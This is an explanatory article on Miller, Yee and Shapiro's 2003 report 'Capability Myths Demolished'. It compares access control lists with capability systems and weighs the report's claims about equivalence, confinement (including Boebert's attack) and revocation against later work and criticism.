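# "Capability Myths Demolished" (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003)

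## The paper and the two kinds of access control it compares

*Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) is a technical report on computer security by Mark S. Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro. Miller was then at the company Combex, Yee at the University of California, Berkeley, and Shapiro at Johns Hopkins University, whose Systems Research Laboratory issued the report. The authors had also submitted it to the USENIX Security conference, which rejected it. Miller announced the rejection in a mailing-list message, *Notice of New Thread* (2003).

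The subject is access control, the part of a computer system that decides which users and programs may do what to which files, devices and other programs. The report compares two ways of doing this. An access control list (ACL) stays with a resource and names everyone who may use it, and how. A capability stays with the user or program: it is an unforgeable reference that picks out a resource and carries the right to use it. Miller and his co-authors set out to refute three beliefs about capabilities:

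- The Equivalence Myth: systems built on ACLs and systems built on capabilities are formally equivalent.
- The Confinement Myth: a capability system cannot keep authority from spreading beyond a chosen set of programs.
- The Irrevocability Myth: nobody can take back access that someone has granted by capability.

The authors thought these beliefs had become common wisdom among students, researchers and practitioners, though they did not assume that any one person held all three. They quote published papers for confinement and revocation, but their evidence that people believed in equivalence is thinner. It includes a footnote in which the security researcher David Wagner says he had thought the two kinds of system roughly equal in expressiveness until one of the authors persuaded him otherwise. The authors also thought these beliefs led designers to avoid capabilities because of imagined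 limits, and led some researchers to add extra access checks to capability systems to fix faults that did not exist.

Writing about AI uses the word "capability" in another sense. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "capabilities" for what AI systems can do, such as generating code or answering olympiad questions in mathematics. A capability in Miller's sense is a right of access, not a skill. A three-line program can use a file if it holds a capability to it, but a far more sophisticated program without one cannot, unless another program that holds one acts for it.

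### The access matrix

A subject is whatever requests access. Depending on the system, it may be a user account together with everything running under it, a single running program, or one software object inside a program. A resource is whatever the subject requests access to. Miller and colleagues define authority as a subject's ability to access a resource.

That last definition is loose, and Miller and Shapiro tightened it in another paper of the same year, *Paradigm Regained*. They use "permission" for what a program may do to things it can reach directly, and "authority" for every effect it can bring about, directly or through others. Suppose Bob has no permission to read a file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies of the text whenever he wants them. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission. What Bob can do therefore depends on how Alice behaves as well as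 on what the system's records allow.

The usual way to picture such records is the access matrix, which comes from Butler Lampson, then at Xerox. Computers of the time protected things with an assortment of unrelated mechanisms, among them passwords, memory registers and per-user file directories, and Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, wanted one abstract model to cover nearly all of them. His matrix has a row for each subject (he called them domains) and a column for each resource. Each cell holds the kinds of access that the subject has to the resource. Miller and colleagues use this small example:

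| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | may read | may write | no access |
| Bob | may read | no access | may read |
| Carol | may read | may write | may read |

On a Unix machine, /etc/passwd holds account records and /etc/motd holds the message users see when they log in. The middle file is an ordinary one belonging to a user.

In the middle column, Alice and Carol have write access to /u/markm/foo and Bob has no access. A system that stores these permissions with the file is using an access control list. When a program running for Bob tries to open the file for writing, the system finds no entry for him in the list and refuses.

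Bob's row shows that he can read /etc/passwd and /etc/motd. If a system stores those two permissions with Bob, they form his capability list, or C-list. Each entry is a capability in Lampson's sense, a pair made up of a resource and the kinds of access to it. Where the system stores permissions affects which questions it can answer quickly. With ACLs, finding out who can write to /u/markm/foo requires reading only one list, but finding everything Bob can access requires reading every ACL on the machine. With C-lists, the first question requires reading every list, while the second requires reading only Bob's.

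Lampson had practical reasons for both arrangements, since most cells in a real matrix are empty and nobody would store it as a grid. He also pointed out that many systems mix the two. When a program opens a file, the system usually checks the file's list once and then gives the program a capability to use for every later read and write.

His matrix could also change, under rules he specified. A subject with "owner" access to a resource may give anyone any kind of access to it. A subject may copy its own access to another subject if that access carries a mark called the copy flag. A subject with "control" over another subject may remove the other's access. He worked through the example of a file handler, the program that manages files for everybody else. When asked to create a file, the handler gets a new name from the system, enters the file in its own tables and gives the requester owner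 access. When a subject later tries to read the file, the handler checks the cell for that subject and file, and refuses if "read" is missing.

According to Miller and colleagues, later generations remembered and taught the grid but forgot the rules. Lampson had pointed out several differences in the protection that ACLs and capabilities give, but Miller complains in his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, that readers often think Lampson said the two differ only as columns differ from rows.

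### Four models

The matrix suggests two models of access control. Miller and colleagues count four, and tell them apart by a set of seven security properties.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the familiar arrangement "ACLs as columns". Their standard examples are Unix file permissions and Windows NT access lists. To access a file, a program passes the file's name to the operating system without presenting any credentials. The system identifies the account the program is running under, then allows or refuses the request based on the permissions stored with the file.

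"Capabilities as rows" divides the same matrix by subject, so each subject has its own list. Real systems of this kind are hard to find. The authors offer POSIX capabilities, a mechanism from a draft Unix standard, but admit that the fit is poor. The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page shows why. Linux divides the powers of the superuser, the all-powerful administrator account, into separate flags, and each thread of a running program has its own set. This does store authority with the subject, but the flags form a fixed list and cover whole classes of action. CAP_CHOWN, for instance, lets a program change the ownership of any file on the machine, and no flag exists for one particular file. The flags therefore could not express Bob's row in the table above, which names two files. The list is also unlikely to become much finer. One flag, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, has absorbed so many powers that the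 manual calls it "the new root", and the manual advises kernel developers to reuse an existing flag where they can, partly because a set has room for only 64.

The next model, "capabilities as keys", comes from an analogy that teachers like. Each resource sits behind a locked door, and people carry keys. Nobody can forge a key, but anyone who holds one can copy it and give the copies to anyone else. To get in, a person has to choose a door and a key that match. The analogy thus separates pointing to a resource from having permission to use it, which a capability might have combined. A person can hold a key without knowing which door it opens, or point to a door without holding its key.

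Miller and colleagues use SPKI as a working example. It is a scheme for digital certificates, described by Ellison, Frantz, Lampson and colleagues (1999) in *SPKI Certificate Theory*. Most certificates at the time served to prove who somebody was, but an SPKI certificate is mainly a signed statement that grants the power to use a resource. The holder presents it when asking for access. Miller and colleagues compare it to a key, since the holder may pass a copy to anyone. The comparison is looser than they suggest, because the certificate names the subject it empowers, often by that subject's cryptographic key, so a copy alone is of little use to a stranger. To pass on the power itself, the holder has to issue another certificate, and SPKI's designers included a yes-or-no control over whether a holder may do so.

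### Object capabilities

The authors defend the last model. In an object-capability system, a capability is a reference from one software object to another, like the ones programmers use all the time in object-oriented languages. Examples are the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS and the programming language E. The authors were not neutral, since Shapiro had built EROS and Miller had designed E.

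Miller and Shapiro illustrate the idea with two Unix commands that copy one file to another. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's command shell passes two file names to the copying program. A file name doesn't grant access to the file, so the program has to open the files itself, and because the user could have typed any name, it has to run with permission to use every file the user can use. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the program two open connections, known as file descriptors, which are all the access it needs. Unix still runs `cat` with the user's full powers, but `cat` could do this job without them.

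A Unix file descriptor is almost an object capability, but programs send descriptors to each other through channels that an ACL controls. In an object-capability system, the channel is itself a capability. Objects can affect one another only by sending messages, and an object can send a message only along a reference it already holds. Any object can both send and receive messages, so there is no division between subjects and resources. To let Bob read a file but not write to it, the system gives him a reference to an intermediary object that responds only to read requests.

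Plain data, such as a number, cannot serve as a right of access, because any program that can work out the number can have it. Miller and Shapiro therefore define a capability as a reference to something other than data.

The 2003 report shows only the most important way an object can get a reference, which is to receive it from another object. Miller gives the full set of rules in his thesis. Alice, Bob and Carol are now software objects, and the rules determine how Bob can get a reference to Carol.

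1. Initial conditions. Bob may hold the reference already when the system starts, or at whatever moment the analysis begins.
2. Creation, which Miller calls parenthood. If Bob exists and Carol does not, Bob can create her. At that moment he holds the only reference to her.
3. Endowment. If Carol exists and Bob does not, then an object that already refers to Carol, say Alice, can create Bob and build the reference into him.
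4. Introduction. If both exist, Bob has to wait for an Alice who holds a reference to him and another to Carol, and who chooses to send him a message with the reference to Carol inside it.

These are the only four ways Bob can get a reference. He can discard or rearrange the ones he has, but neither gives him a new one. Miller sums the rules up as "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that if no chain of references joins two groups of objects, nothing either group does can create one. He calls his rules essentially a restatement of the "locality laws" that Carl Hewitt and Henry Baker published in the 1970s.

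The rules hold only if the language or operating system prevents objects from getting references or communicating in any other way. C++ and Java don't do this, so neither is an object-capability system as it stands. In C++, a programmer can forge a reference by turning an ordinary integer into a pointer. Java prevents that, but two objects with no reference to each other can still communicate through global variables that any part of a program can change.

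### One word for three models

Miller and colleagues think the myths have lasted because "capability" has been used for three of these models: rows, keys and objects. Someone thinking of rows reads the access matrix by row instead of by column, so capabilities seem obviously equivalent to ACLs. To someone thinking of keys, the other two beliefs seem just as obvious, and Miller and colleagues grant that both are true in the keys model. They found the same confusion in the research literature. In 2001, Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell compared three formal models of access control, one of which they described as capabilities as references. Subjects in that model could pass a capability to anybody without a prior connection, so Miller and colleagues class it as keys and conclude that the comparison left out object capabilities.

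Under this diagnosis, much depends on which meaning of "capability" is most justified. If the word can fairly mean a key, then two of the myths are true of some capabilities and false of others, a much weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Miller, Yee and Shapiro reply that in practice all the major capability systems they knew of used object references. The exceptions they could find were marginal: POSIX capabilities, a short-lived Netscape extension to Java, and split capabilities, which their inventors contrasted with the pure kind.

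This history is mostly right but slightly oversimplified. "Capability Myths Demolished" lists CAL-TSS, an early time-sharing system that Lampson helped to design, as fully fitting the object-capability model, including the requirement that Alice must have access to Bob before she can pass him anything. Three years later, Miller wrote that CAL-TSS did not impose this requirement and that Lampson's 1971 account of capabilities had also omitted it. One misclassified system barely weakens a claim about the great majority, but it suggests that some of the people who built the early systems used "capability" to mean something closer to a key, and that this looser usage dates from almost the start.

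## Are access control lists and capabilities equivalent?

The argument for equivalence is short:

1. A system's access matrix, the grid of who may do what to which resource, contains everything that matters about its access control.
2. An ACL system stores the matrix by column, and a capability system stores it by row.
3. Anyone who has all the columns can work out all the rows, and vice versa.
4. So the two kinds of system hold the same information and differ only in how they file it.

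Miller and colleagues reject the first step of the equivalence argument because the matrix records permissions only at one moment, and a security model also needs rules for how they change. In the example matrix, Alice can write to /u/markm/foo and Bob has no access to it. Two systems with this same matrix can differ in whether Alice can give Bob access. On an ordinary Unix machine, she can't unless she owns the file. In an object-capability system, she can pass him her reference to the file if she also holds a reference to him.

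Miller and colleagues add in a footnote that ACL systems and capability systems can't be called equivalent once their rules for changing access are written down, because those rules differ. This claim is slightly too strong. The 2001 comparison by Chander, Dean and Mitchell did model such changes, and according to Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, it proved ACLs equivalent to capabilities as rows. So the equivalence holds for one model of capabilities, even with rules for change. Whether it holds for the others depends on properties that the rows model leaves open.

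### Which way the references point

An access control list is stored with the resource and refers to subjects, so a program needs a separate way to specify which file to access, usually a file name. With capabilities, the subject holds a reference to the resource, and a program can use that one reference both to specify the file and to access it.

Miller and colleagues define Property A, "no designation without authority", to mean that whoever can point to a resource can also use it. They argue that no ACL system can have this property, because it stores permissions with the resource, separately from the resource's name. For example, anyone can type /etc/passwd, whether or not they have permission to read it. The capabilities-as-rows model allows Property A but doesn't require it.

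Property B, dynamic subject creation, means that subjects can create new subjects while the system runs. This is awkward with ACLs because they have to name subjects, and whoever maintains them can't easily keep track of subjects that constantly appear and disappear. ACL systems therefore tend to use broad, stable subjects such as user accounts, and treat every program a user starts as the same subject. In a capability system, each running program or object can be its own subject because its authority is stored with it.

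Property C concerns who can change permissions. With ACLs, this power usually comes with control of the resource, so an owner who can add Bob to a file's list can also remove Carol from it. In capability systems, subjects manage their own authority. Alice can pass on or discard her own access, but she can't change Carol's.

Under Property D, "no ambient authority", a program has to select the authority it uses. Unix file permissions lack this property because the system applies them automatically, based on who is making the request. Under Property G, "dynamic resource creation", the system can control access to individual resources, such as files, that are created and deleted while it runs. POSIX capabilities lack this property because their flags form a fixed set.

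| Property | ACLs | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | no (impossible) | possible | no | yes |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| C. Authority managed by subject | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| D. No ambient authority | no | no | yes | yes |
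| G. Dynamic resource creation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Miller and colleagues call only Property A "impossible" for ACLs. They say they know of no ACL system with Property B or C, but acknowledge that the matrix does not rule out either. Lampson had suggested that individual processes (running programs) could be subjects. Rajani and colleagues likewise see no theoretical reason why an ACL system could not have every property except A.

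### Processes as subjects since 2003

In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no ACL system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. That is no longer true.

*Making Linux Protection Mechanisms Egalitarian with UserFS* (Kim and Zeldovich, 2010) describes a Linux extension that lets any program create user IDs, the numbers Unix uses to identify accounts. In standard Unix, only the administrator can do this. With the extension, a program can set file permissions for an ID it has created and run one of its own components under that ID. Kim and Zeldovich adapted Google's Chromium browser and other programs to work this way.

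UserFS was a prototype, but widely used systems do something similar. On Android, an app can ask for a service to run in an isolated process, and the system gives it its own user ID each time it starts, as Hackborn explains in *Add new feature for running services in "isolated" sandbox processes*. On Linux, the service manager systemd can assign a user ID when a service starts and release it when the service stops. *Dynamic Users with systemd* (2017) describes a set-up in which each incoming network connection gets a new process with a new ID.

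These systems also had the naming problem that Miller and colleagues had described. systemd has a pool of only 4,336 temporary user IDs, so it has to reuse them. Unix files record their owner's ID, so a new service given a reused ID could read any files the previous holder had left behind. To prevent this, systemd stops such services from writing to most of the disk, deletes their temporary files and puts any lasting data behind a directory that other accounts cannot enter. Kim and Zeldovich attached a 64-bit counter to each user ID to tell successive holders apart, but they could not extend it to ordinary files without changing large parts of the kernel.

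Android's solution relies less on access control lists. An isolated process starts under a new user ID with almost no permissions. In Chrome, the main browser process then sends it an open file descriptor through which the two communicate, according to Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*. What the isolated process can do after that depends largely on the connections it receives, which work much like object capabilities.

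Coarser subjects remain common. Desktop applications typically all run under the same user ID, according to Chromium's document. Windows can give an application container its own identifier, which an administrator or program adds to a file's ACL (Microsoft, *Implementing an AppContainer*). For AI agents, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate standard account on the user's device, and its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes distinct accounts for agents' sessions. Separate agent accounts are finer than one account per person, but a session may contain many processes.

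### Least privilege

Properties B and G matter because of the principle of least privilege, that each program should run with only the authority its task needs. Suppose a mail program has to open a suspicious attachment, one of Kim and Zeldovich's examples. Without Property B, the attachment viewer counts as the same subject as the user, so it can read and change all the user's files. Without Property G, the viewer might be a separate subject, but the system could grant it only broad powers, not access to that attachment alone.

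Miller and colleagues call both properties necessary but not sufficient. A system could have both and still give the viewer far too much access. They rate least privilege "infeasible" under ACLs, and their conclusion lists the inability to delegate narrowly to new processes among the "fatal flaws" of ACL systems. The rating depends on the absence of Property B, which they had observed only in practice, so it fairly describes Unix and Windows NT in 2003 but not ACLs in general. With UserFS, the mail program can create a new user ID for the viewer and restrict the viewer's access to files and the network.

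### The confused deputy

Properties A and D are relevant to a different problem, which Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The events he recounts took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. One user gave BILL as the name of the debugging file. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

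Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's directory would block people with good reasons to send output elsewhere. Barring it from writing debugging output to SYSX would block anyone with legitimate access to that directory. A special rule for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use when it wrote a file.

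Miller and colleagues simplify the story by giving the compiler write access to BILL itself, so it can store billing information. The three arrangements then have the following results.

Under ambient authority, the user sends the compiler the name BILL. The compiler makes one request to open BILL for debugging output and another to open it for billing. The two requests look identical, so the system allows both. *ACLs don't*, a technical report from HP Labs, argues more generally that ACL systems cannot make correct access decisions when more than two parties interact, because they don't keep the information they need as messages pass from one party to the next. It traces cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in, to the same fault.

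With keys, the compiler has a key to BILL and can label that key "for billing". The user has to supply a key along with the name of the debugging file. If the user names BILL, the user's key doesn't fit and the request fails. This protection depends on how its programmers wrote the compiler. If the compiler tries every key it has until one works, it will open BILL with its billing key and overwrite the records.

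With object capabilities, the user passes the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a file name, and a user who has no reference to the billing file, BILL, can't pass one. The compiler writes debugging output through the user's reference and billing information through its own. A user who holds a write reference to BILL could still have the compiler overwrite it, but could also overwrite it directly.

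The keys case has Property D without Property A, and it leaves room for mistakes. A system cannot have A without D. Every request has to indicate which resource it is for. If indicating a resource always brings the authority to use it, then every request also selects the authority it uses, and no authority takes effect without being selected.

Tymshare's fix was a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler choose between its own permission and the user's. This gave an ACL system part of Property D. Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the fix did not extend easily to authority over things other than files. The rules for opening a file had also been growing, and the last time he wrote them down they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

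### A formal comparison

Rajani and colleagues built a small programming language to test part of Miller and colleagues' informal argument mathematically. Each piece of code in the language runs with the rank of some principal, such as a user or a program, and each memory location has an owner. Code may write to a location only if its principal ranks at least as high as the owner.

Rajani and colleagues then gave the language two sets of rules for enforcing this policy. The access control rules check the ranks when code tries to write. The capability rules check them earlier, whenever code computes a write reference, and require the code's principal to rank high enough to use it. Code therefore never holds a write reference that it isn't allowed to use, which is how they represent Property A.

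Their theorem is that any step the capability rules allow, the access control rules allow too. If H is the memory and P the program before the step, and H′ and P′ are the same things afterwards, then

⟨H, P⟩ →C ⟨H′, P′⟩ implies ⟨H, P⟩ →A ⟨H′, P′⟩,

where C marks the capability rules and A the access control rules. The converse is false, and one line of code is enough to show it:

`Wr1 := Wr2`

Here Wr1 and Wr2 are references for writing to the locations r1 and r2, and the line stores the reference to r2 inside r1. If the code may write to r1 but not to r2, the line can run under the access control rules because only r1 changes. It can't run under the capability rules because the code would have to hold a reference to r2, so access control is strictly more permissive.

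Both sets of rules stop code from writing where the policy forbids it. The extra freedom under access control is to handle references that the code cannot use itself. This can do harm, because the code can leave such a reference for a more privileged program to use, as Tymshare's user did with the name BILL.

Rajani and colleagues present the theorem as a formal justification of the 2003 argument against equivalence. The theorem does justify that argument for Property A, but their capability rules are stricter than those of many object-capability systems because they check every computed value against a stated policy. The closest practical example they give is Firefox, which filters the references that pass between websites. In a system that treats holding a reference as sufficient permission, the one-line program would run whenever the code had obtained both references. Rajani and colleagues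 considered that design and set it aside because a bug could then leak a reference without breaking any stated rule.

Rajani and colleagues also found that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. They define a program as free of such attacks if, for each location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker can't influence what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same value directly. The capability rules do stop the compiler attack, in which the attacker gives the deputy its reference, a case they call explicit designation.

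In implicit designation, the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. Their simplest example is a privileged program that copies a value from a place the attacker controls to one the attacker cannot write to. This could represent an SQL injection attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the web server passes them to a database. The server uses the right database for the right purpose, so no check on references will catch the problem. In another example, the attacker controls only a true-or-false value, which determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42.

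Capabilities do stop all such attacks if no privileged code starts out with a reference to anything the attacker wants to change, except code that the programmer has expressly approved to act on outside input. Rajani and colleagues concede that this restriction would make their language useless for nearly all practical purposes. They instead track where each value came from and block low-ranked sources from influencing high-ranked locations. The full version, which also tracks influence through "if" statements and loops, prevents every such attack in their language but also halts some harmless programs.

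This narrows the 2003 case for capabilities but does not overturn it. "Capability Myths Demolished" claims that Property A prevents one common type of confused deputy, in which an attacker designates a resource they may not access, and says that no security model can prevent bad programs. But it also defines a confused deputy more broadly, as any deputy manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. That definition covers SQL injection, which Property A does not prevent.

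### Was the comparison fair?

Jerry Leichter (2015) raised a different objection in *Do capabilities work?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. He praised the 2003 report but called it in effect a polemic that "cheats a bit" in two ways. He said it answers complaints about capabilities by pointing to improved versions of them, without allowing ACLs the same improvements. He recalled that the operating system VMS combined a file's own list with lists for the running process, its group and the whole system. He also said the report picks examples that suit capabilities.

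His counterexample was a rule that only people working in Area 51 may use a certain file. Staff come and go, so the set of people allowed to use the file changes over time. An ACL system could attach a test to the file and run it whenever someone tries to open the file. He argued that a capability system would have to store the test somewhere and add or remove people's capabilities whenever the result changed, which amounts to keeping hidden ACLs.

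Bill Frantz, whom Miller and colleagues thank for comments on their report, replied to both charges. He wrote that the report uses no extensions to the object-capability model, and that object-capability systems such as Hydra and KeyKOS date from the 1970s. He also thought that capabilities supported many policies that ACLs did not, including least privilege. For Area 51, Frantz (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, proposed giving each file in KeyKOS's Unix environment a reference to an object that returns yes or no when someone tries to open the file. In the same discussion, Ben Laurie (2015), also thanked in the report, suggested a program that holds all the capabilities and grants or denies each request, and remarked that "Policy that is defined as an ACL looks like ACLs."

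Leichter objected that Frantz's version left the real decision to outside code and was no longer recognisable as a capability. Frantz answered that he had wanted to show that capability systems can implement ACLs, and admitted that he had been lazy in starting from a capability system that already implemented them.

Frantz is right about the history, so Leichter's charge that the paper used improved capabilities fails as stated. The comparison is still uneven, because "Capability Myths Demolished" judges ACLs mainly by the Unix and Windows file systems of its day, and capabilities by research systems and others that few people used. Process-level user IDs show how much an improved ACL system could do. Leichter's complaint about the examples is also fair, since the paper doesn't work through any policy that ACLs handle more naturally. Frantz and Laurie showed that capability systems can enforce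 such a policy, but only by adding a component that does an ACL's job.

By the end, Leichter was arguing from experience that capabilities were the most natural way to implement access control inside an object-oriented program, but that something like an ACL was usually better for stating policies to users, who tend to think in terms of groups of people. He had yet to see a plausible way to show users the combined effect of all the rules in a system.

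## Can capabilities confine and revoke authority?

The Confinement Myth is about whether a program that receives a capability can pass it to anyone it likes, and the Irrevocability Myth is about whether the giver can take the access back.

Karger (1988), in *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, wrote that capability systems had "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". By the usual definition, holding a capability is necessary and sufficient for access, and programs can pass capabilities to each other or leave them in shared storage. Designers can easily add another check to an ACL system at the point where it checks a list before granting access, but a capability system has no such point.

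His example was a Trojan horse, a program that appears useful but does hidden harm. It picks up a capability to write to a low-classified file, perhaps from a place that anyone may read. Leaving the capability there breaks no rule. Later, a user with a higher clearance gives the program access to a secret file, and it copies the contents into the low-classified one, where someone else can read them.

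Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues (1997), in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*, made a similar criticism about programs downloaded from the internet. They thought the system should approve any transfer of a privilege from one program to another. In an unmodified capability system, two programs that can exchange references can share capabilities without approval, which they called "the fundamental flaw". Anyone who gives a program a capability has to trust the program to protect it, and there is no limit to the number of downloaded programs that would need this trust. In 2006, Fong still described this as a common criticism.

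### Boebert's attack

Much of this literature relied on a short 1984 conference paper by the security researcher W. E. Boebert. He considered two rules from military security, where each subject has a clearance and each resource has a classification. Under the Simple Security Property, a subject may read only resources classified at or below its clearance. Under the *-property, it may write only to resources classified at or above its clearance. Together the rules let information move up but not down.

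Boebert's example has two levels. Alice and a memory segment called Low are at the lower level, and Bob and a segment called High are at the upper. An oracle that knows everyone's level hands out capabilities according to the two rules. Alice can read and write Low and can write to High. Bob can read and write High and can read Low. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Alice writes her Write-Low capability into the Low segment.
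2. Bob, who may read Low, reads the capability out of it.
3. Bob can now write to Low, which the oracle would never have allowed.
4. Bob reads secret data from High and writes it to Low, where Alice can read it.

Alice and Bob have to cooperate, but a rule against leaks needs to hold even when they do.

### Separating capabilities from data

Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works on the machine Boebert described. The attack works only if Alice can store a capability with an ordinary write and Bob can collect it with an ordinary read. In KeyKOS, EROS and E, the operating system or language keeps capabilities apart from data and uses different operations for each.

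They therefore rerun the example with separate rights to read data, write data, read capabilities and write capabilities. The oracle follows the same rules as before, but never lets anyone read or write capabilities across levels. Alice can still store her Write-Low capability in Low, but Bob can't retrieve it because he can read only data from Low.

Kain and Landwehr (1987), in *On Access Checking in Capability-Based Systems*, support this diagnosis. They wrote that a system cannot enforce the military rules if the same rules govern passing capabilities and copying data. Miller and Shapiro accuse them of repeating Boebert's impossibility claim, but Kain and Landwehr's claim is narrower because it applies only under this condition.

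Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert is right where the condition holds. In the distributed operating system Amoeba, a capability is a string of bits, so a program can put one in any file or message. The researcher Li Gong wrote in 1989 that a capability "is just a bit string" and can spread undetected. That is true of Amoeba but not of KeyKOS or EROS.

Separating capabilities from data controls what a channel can carry. Property F, "access-controlled delegation channels", requires Alice to have a reference to Bob before she can pass him anything, so a group of programs can't give Bob a capability if no chain of references connects them to him. Miller and colleagues discuss only whether the group can reach Bob, but a chain from Bob to the group also matters, because if Bob can send Alice a message, he can include a reference to himself.

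This partly answers the criticism by Wallach and colleagues. They were right that programs can share capabilities if they can exchange references, but they overlooked that a system can prevent that exchange. Programs that must work together still need a more selective control than isolation.

Miller and colleagues support their argument with a formal proof from Shapiro and Weber's *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000). They say the proof applies to any capability system that controls the movement of data and capabilities independently, and that it establishes both confinement and the *-property. A Cambridge Computer Laboratory reading list describes the result more narrowly, as a proof that EROS uses a correct test of confinement.

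Later work on seL4, a small capability-based operating system kernel, provides stronger evidence about authority. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* presents a computer-checked proof that applies to the kernel's actual C code. The proof covers "authority confinement", which means that a subject cannot pass authority to others without explicit authority to do so, and integrity, which means that nobody can write information without write authority. Neither property is the *-property, which is meant to keep secrets from flowing downwards.

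### Is the repaired machine still "unmodified"?

Boebert's claim was only about "unmodified" capability machines, which he defined as those where capabilities alone control programs' access to storage. Miller and colleagues say their repaired machine meets this definition. They are right, because it has more kinds of capability but no other kind of check. Karger's objection is harder to answer because he treated the free movement of capabilities as part of how such systems normally work.

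Yet Karger also discussed systems that restricted this movement, and his complaints about them were practical. The HYDRA operating system could run a program in a confined mode, which prevented the program from storing anything in objects that existed before it started. An editor that saved its progress to an existing file would stop working in this mode, even if everything involved had the same classification. PSOS, an unbuilt design, didn't allow write capabilities to be stored in protected documents, which would also break some harmless software.

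The repair to Boebert's machine is less restrictive, because programs can still store capabilities at their own level. But it stops Bob from taking any capability out of Low, even a harmless read-only one, so he couldn't follow a directory of references kept there. EROS avoided this problem with "weak" capabilities, which Heiser (2002) describes in lecture notes on the system. Any capability that a program reads through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself. If Bob's access to Low were weak, he could take out Alice's Write-Low capability, but it would only let him read.

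Karger also stated that KeyKOS "achieves confinement". It does this with factories, which create new copies of a program and let the customer check that a copy starts without capabilities it could use to leak data. Karger objected to the overhead. A highly classified program could read data with a lower classification only through a separate trusted program, which took two calls between protected domains and two returns. In his own design, the same access was an ordinary memory read.

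Miller and colleagues understate this objection when they describe it as KeyKOS occasionally needing two calls instead of one. But they are right that KeyKOS can confine programs, even if it does so slowly. Karger's claim of a "fundamental inability" contradicts his own account of KeyKOS.

His alternative, SCAP, made a capability necessary but no longer sufficient for access. When a program first uses a capability, the security kernel compares the file's classification with the level at which the program is running, and stores the result so later uses are fast. If a program has a read-write capability to a low-classified file but is working for a user at a higher level, it can read the file but not write to it.

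ACL systems need a similar addition. Karger called it "quite natural" to add a classification check to an ACL system, which implies that a plain one lacks it. He also thought that controls that leave sharing to users were inherently vulnerable to Trojan horses, whether they used ACLs or capability lists. So if an unmodified capability machine fails the military test, an unmodified ACL machine does too.

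### Confinement by ordinary programs

Miller and Shapiro offer a different counterexample, which puts the restriction in a small program instead of the kernel. A customer, Cassie, wants information to flow from Q, a program with secret clearance, to Bond, a program with top secret clearance, but not back. She trusts neither program, and both run code from a manufacturer called Max.

1. Max packages his code in a factory that contains no references to anything outside itself.
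2. Cassie uses the factory to create Q and Bond, so each starts with only the references she gives it.
3. She creates a variable that holds a whole number, along with two small objects. One can only write the variable and the other can only read it.
4. She gives the writer to Q and the reader to Bond.

This arrangement is a data diode. Boebert's attack requires Q to send the writer a capability for Bond to collect, but the writer accepts only whole numbers. Q also can't read back the number it has just written. However, the diode works only if the system can tell numbers from capabilities. If capabilities are plain bits, as in Amoeba, Q could send one as a number.

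Miller and Shapiro concede that an analysis of the references alone would support Boebert. The writer and reader share a variable, and only their code prevents them from passing a capability through it. Miller and Shapiro argue that 30 years of formal work mistakenly ignored such code by treating every program as hostile, including those written to enforce security. Their approach depends on someone writing those programs correctly.

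They also use "confinement" in a more limited sense than Karger, who wanted to stop information flowing from a higher class to a lower one across a whole system. Cassie can confine only programs she starts herself. If Max offered his calculator as a service that was already running, she couldn't tell what it was connected to. The owner of a computer can impose rules like Karger's on everyone by setting them up at the start, and KeySafe was a detailed design for this on KeyKOS. Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, in which a program signals through side effects, such as how long it takes to respond.

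### Taking access back

Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that with capabilities as unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Once Bob has a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even whoever created the resource. Miller and colleagues accept this but deny that it makes access permanent. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she can avoid giving him a reference to Carol in the first place:

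1. Alice creates two linked objects, F and R. F passes messages to R, and R holds a reference to Carol.
2. She gives Bob a reference to F and keeps R for herself.
3. Bob uses F as if it were Carol. His messages go through F and R to Carol.
4. To end his access, Alice tells R to stop. R drops its reference to Carol.

Bob still has his capability to F, but it no longer does anything. If he has shared his access with Ted, he can only have given Ted a reference to F. Ted therefore loses access at the same moment, even if Alice doesn't know he exists.

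David Redell had described the technique nearly thirty years earlier, in his 1974 doctoral thesis. Miller and Shapiro note that, as far as they know, nobody who called revocation impossible had pointed to a flaw in his reasoning. Forwarding slows every message down. Karger suggested storing the result of following the chain so that most uses would be quick, and KeyKOS and EROS both did this. In EROS, a central program could insert forwarders into capabilities and revoke them when the security policy changed, but Heiser noted that he had no data on the overhead.

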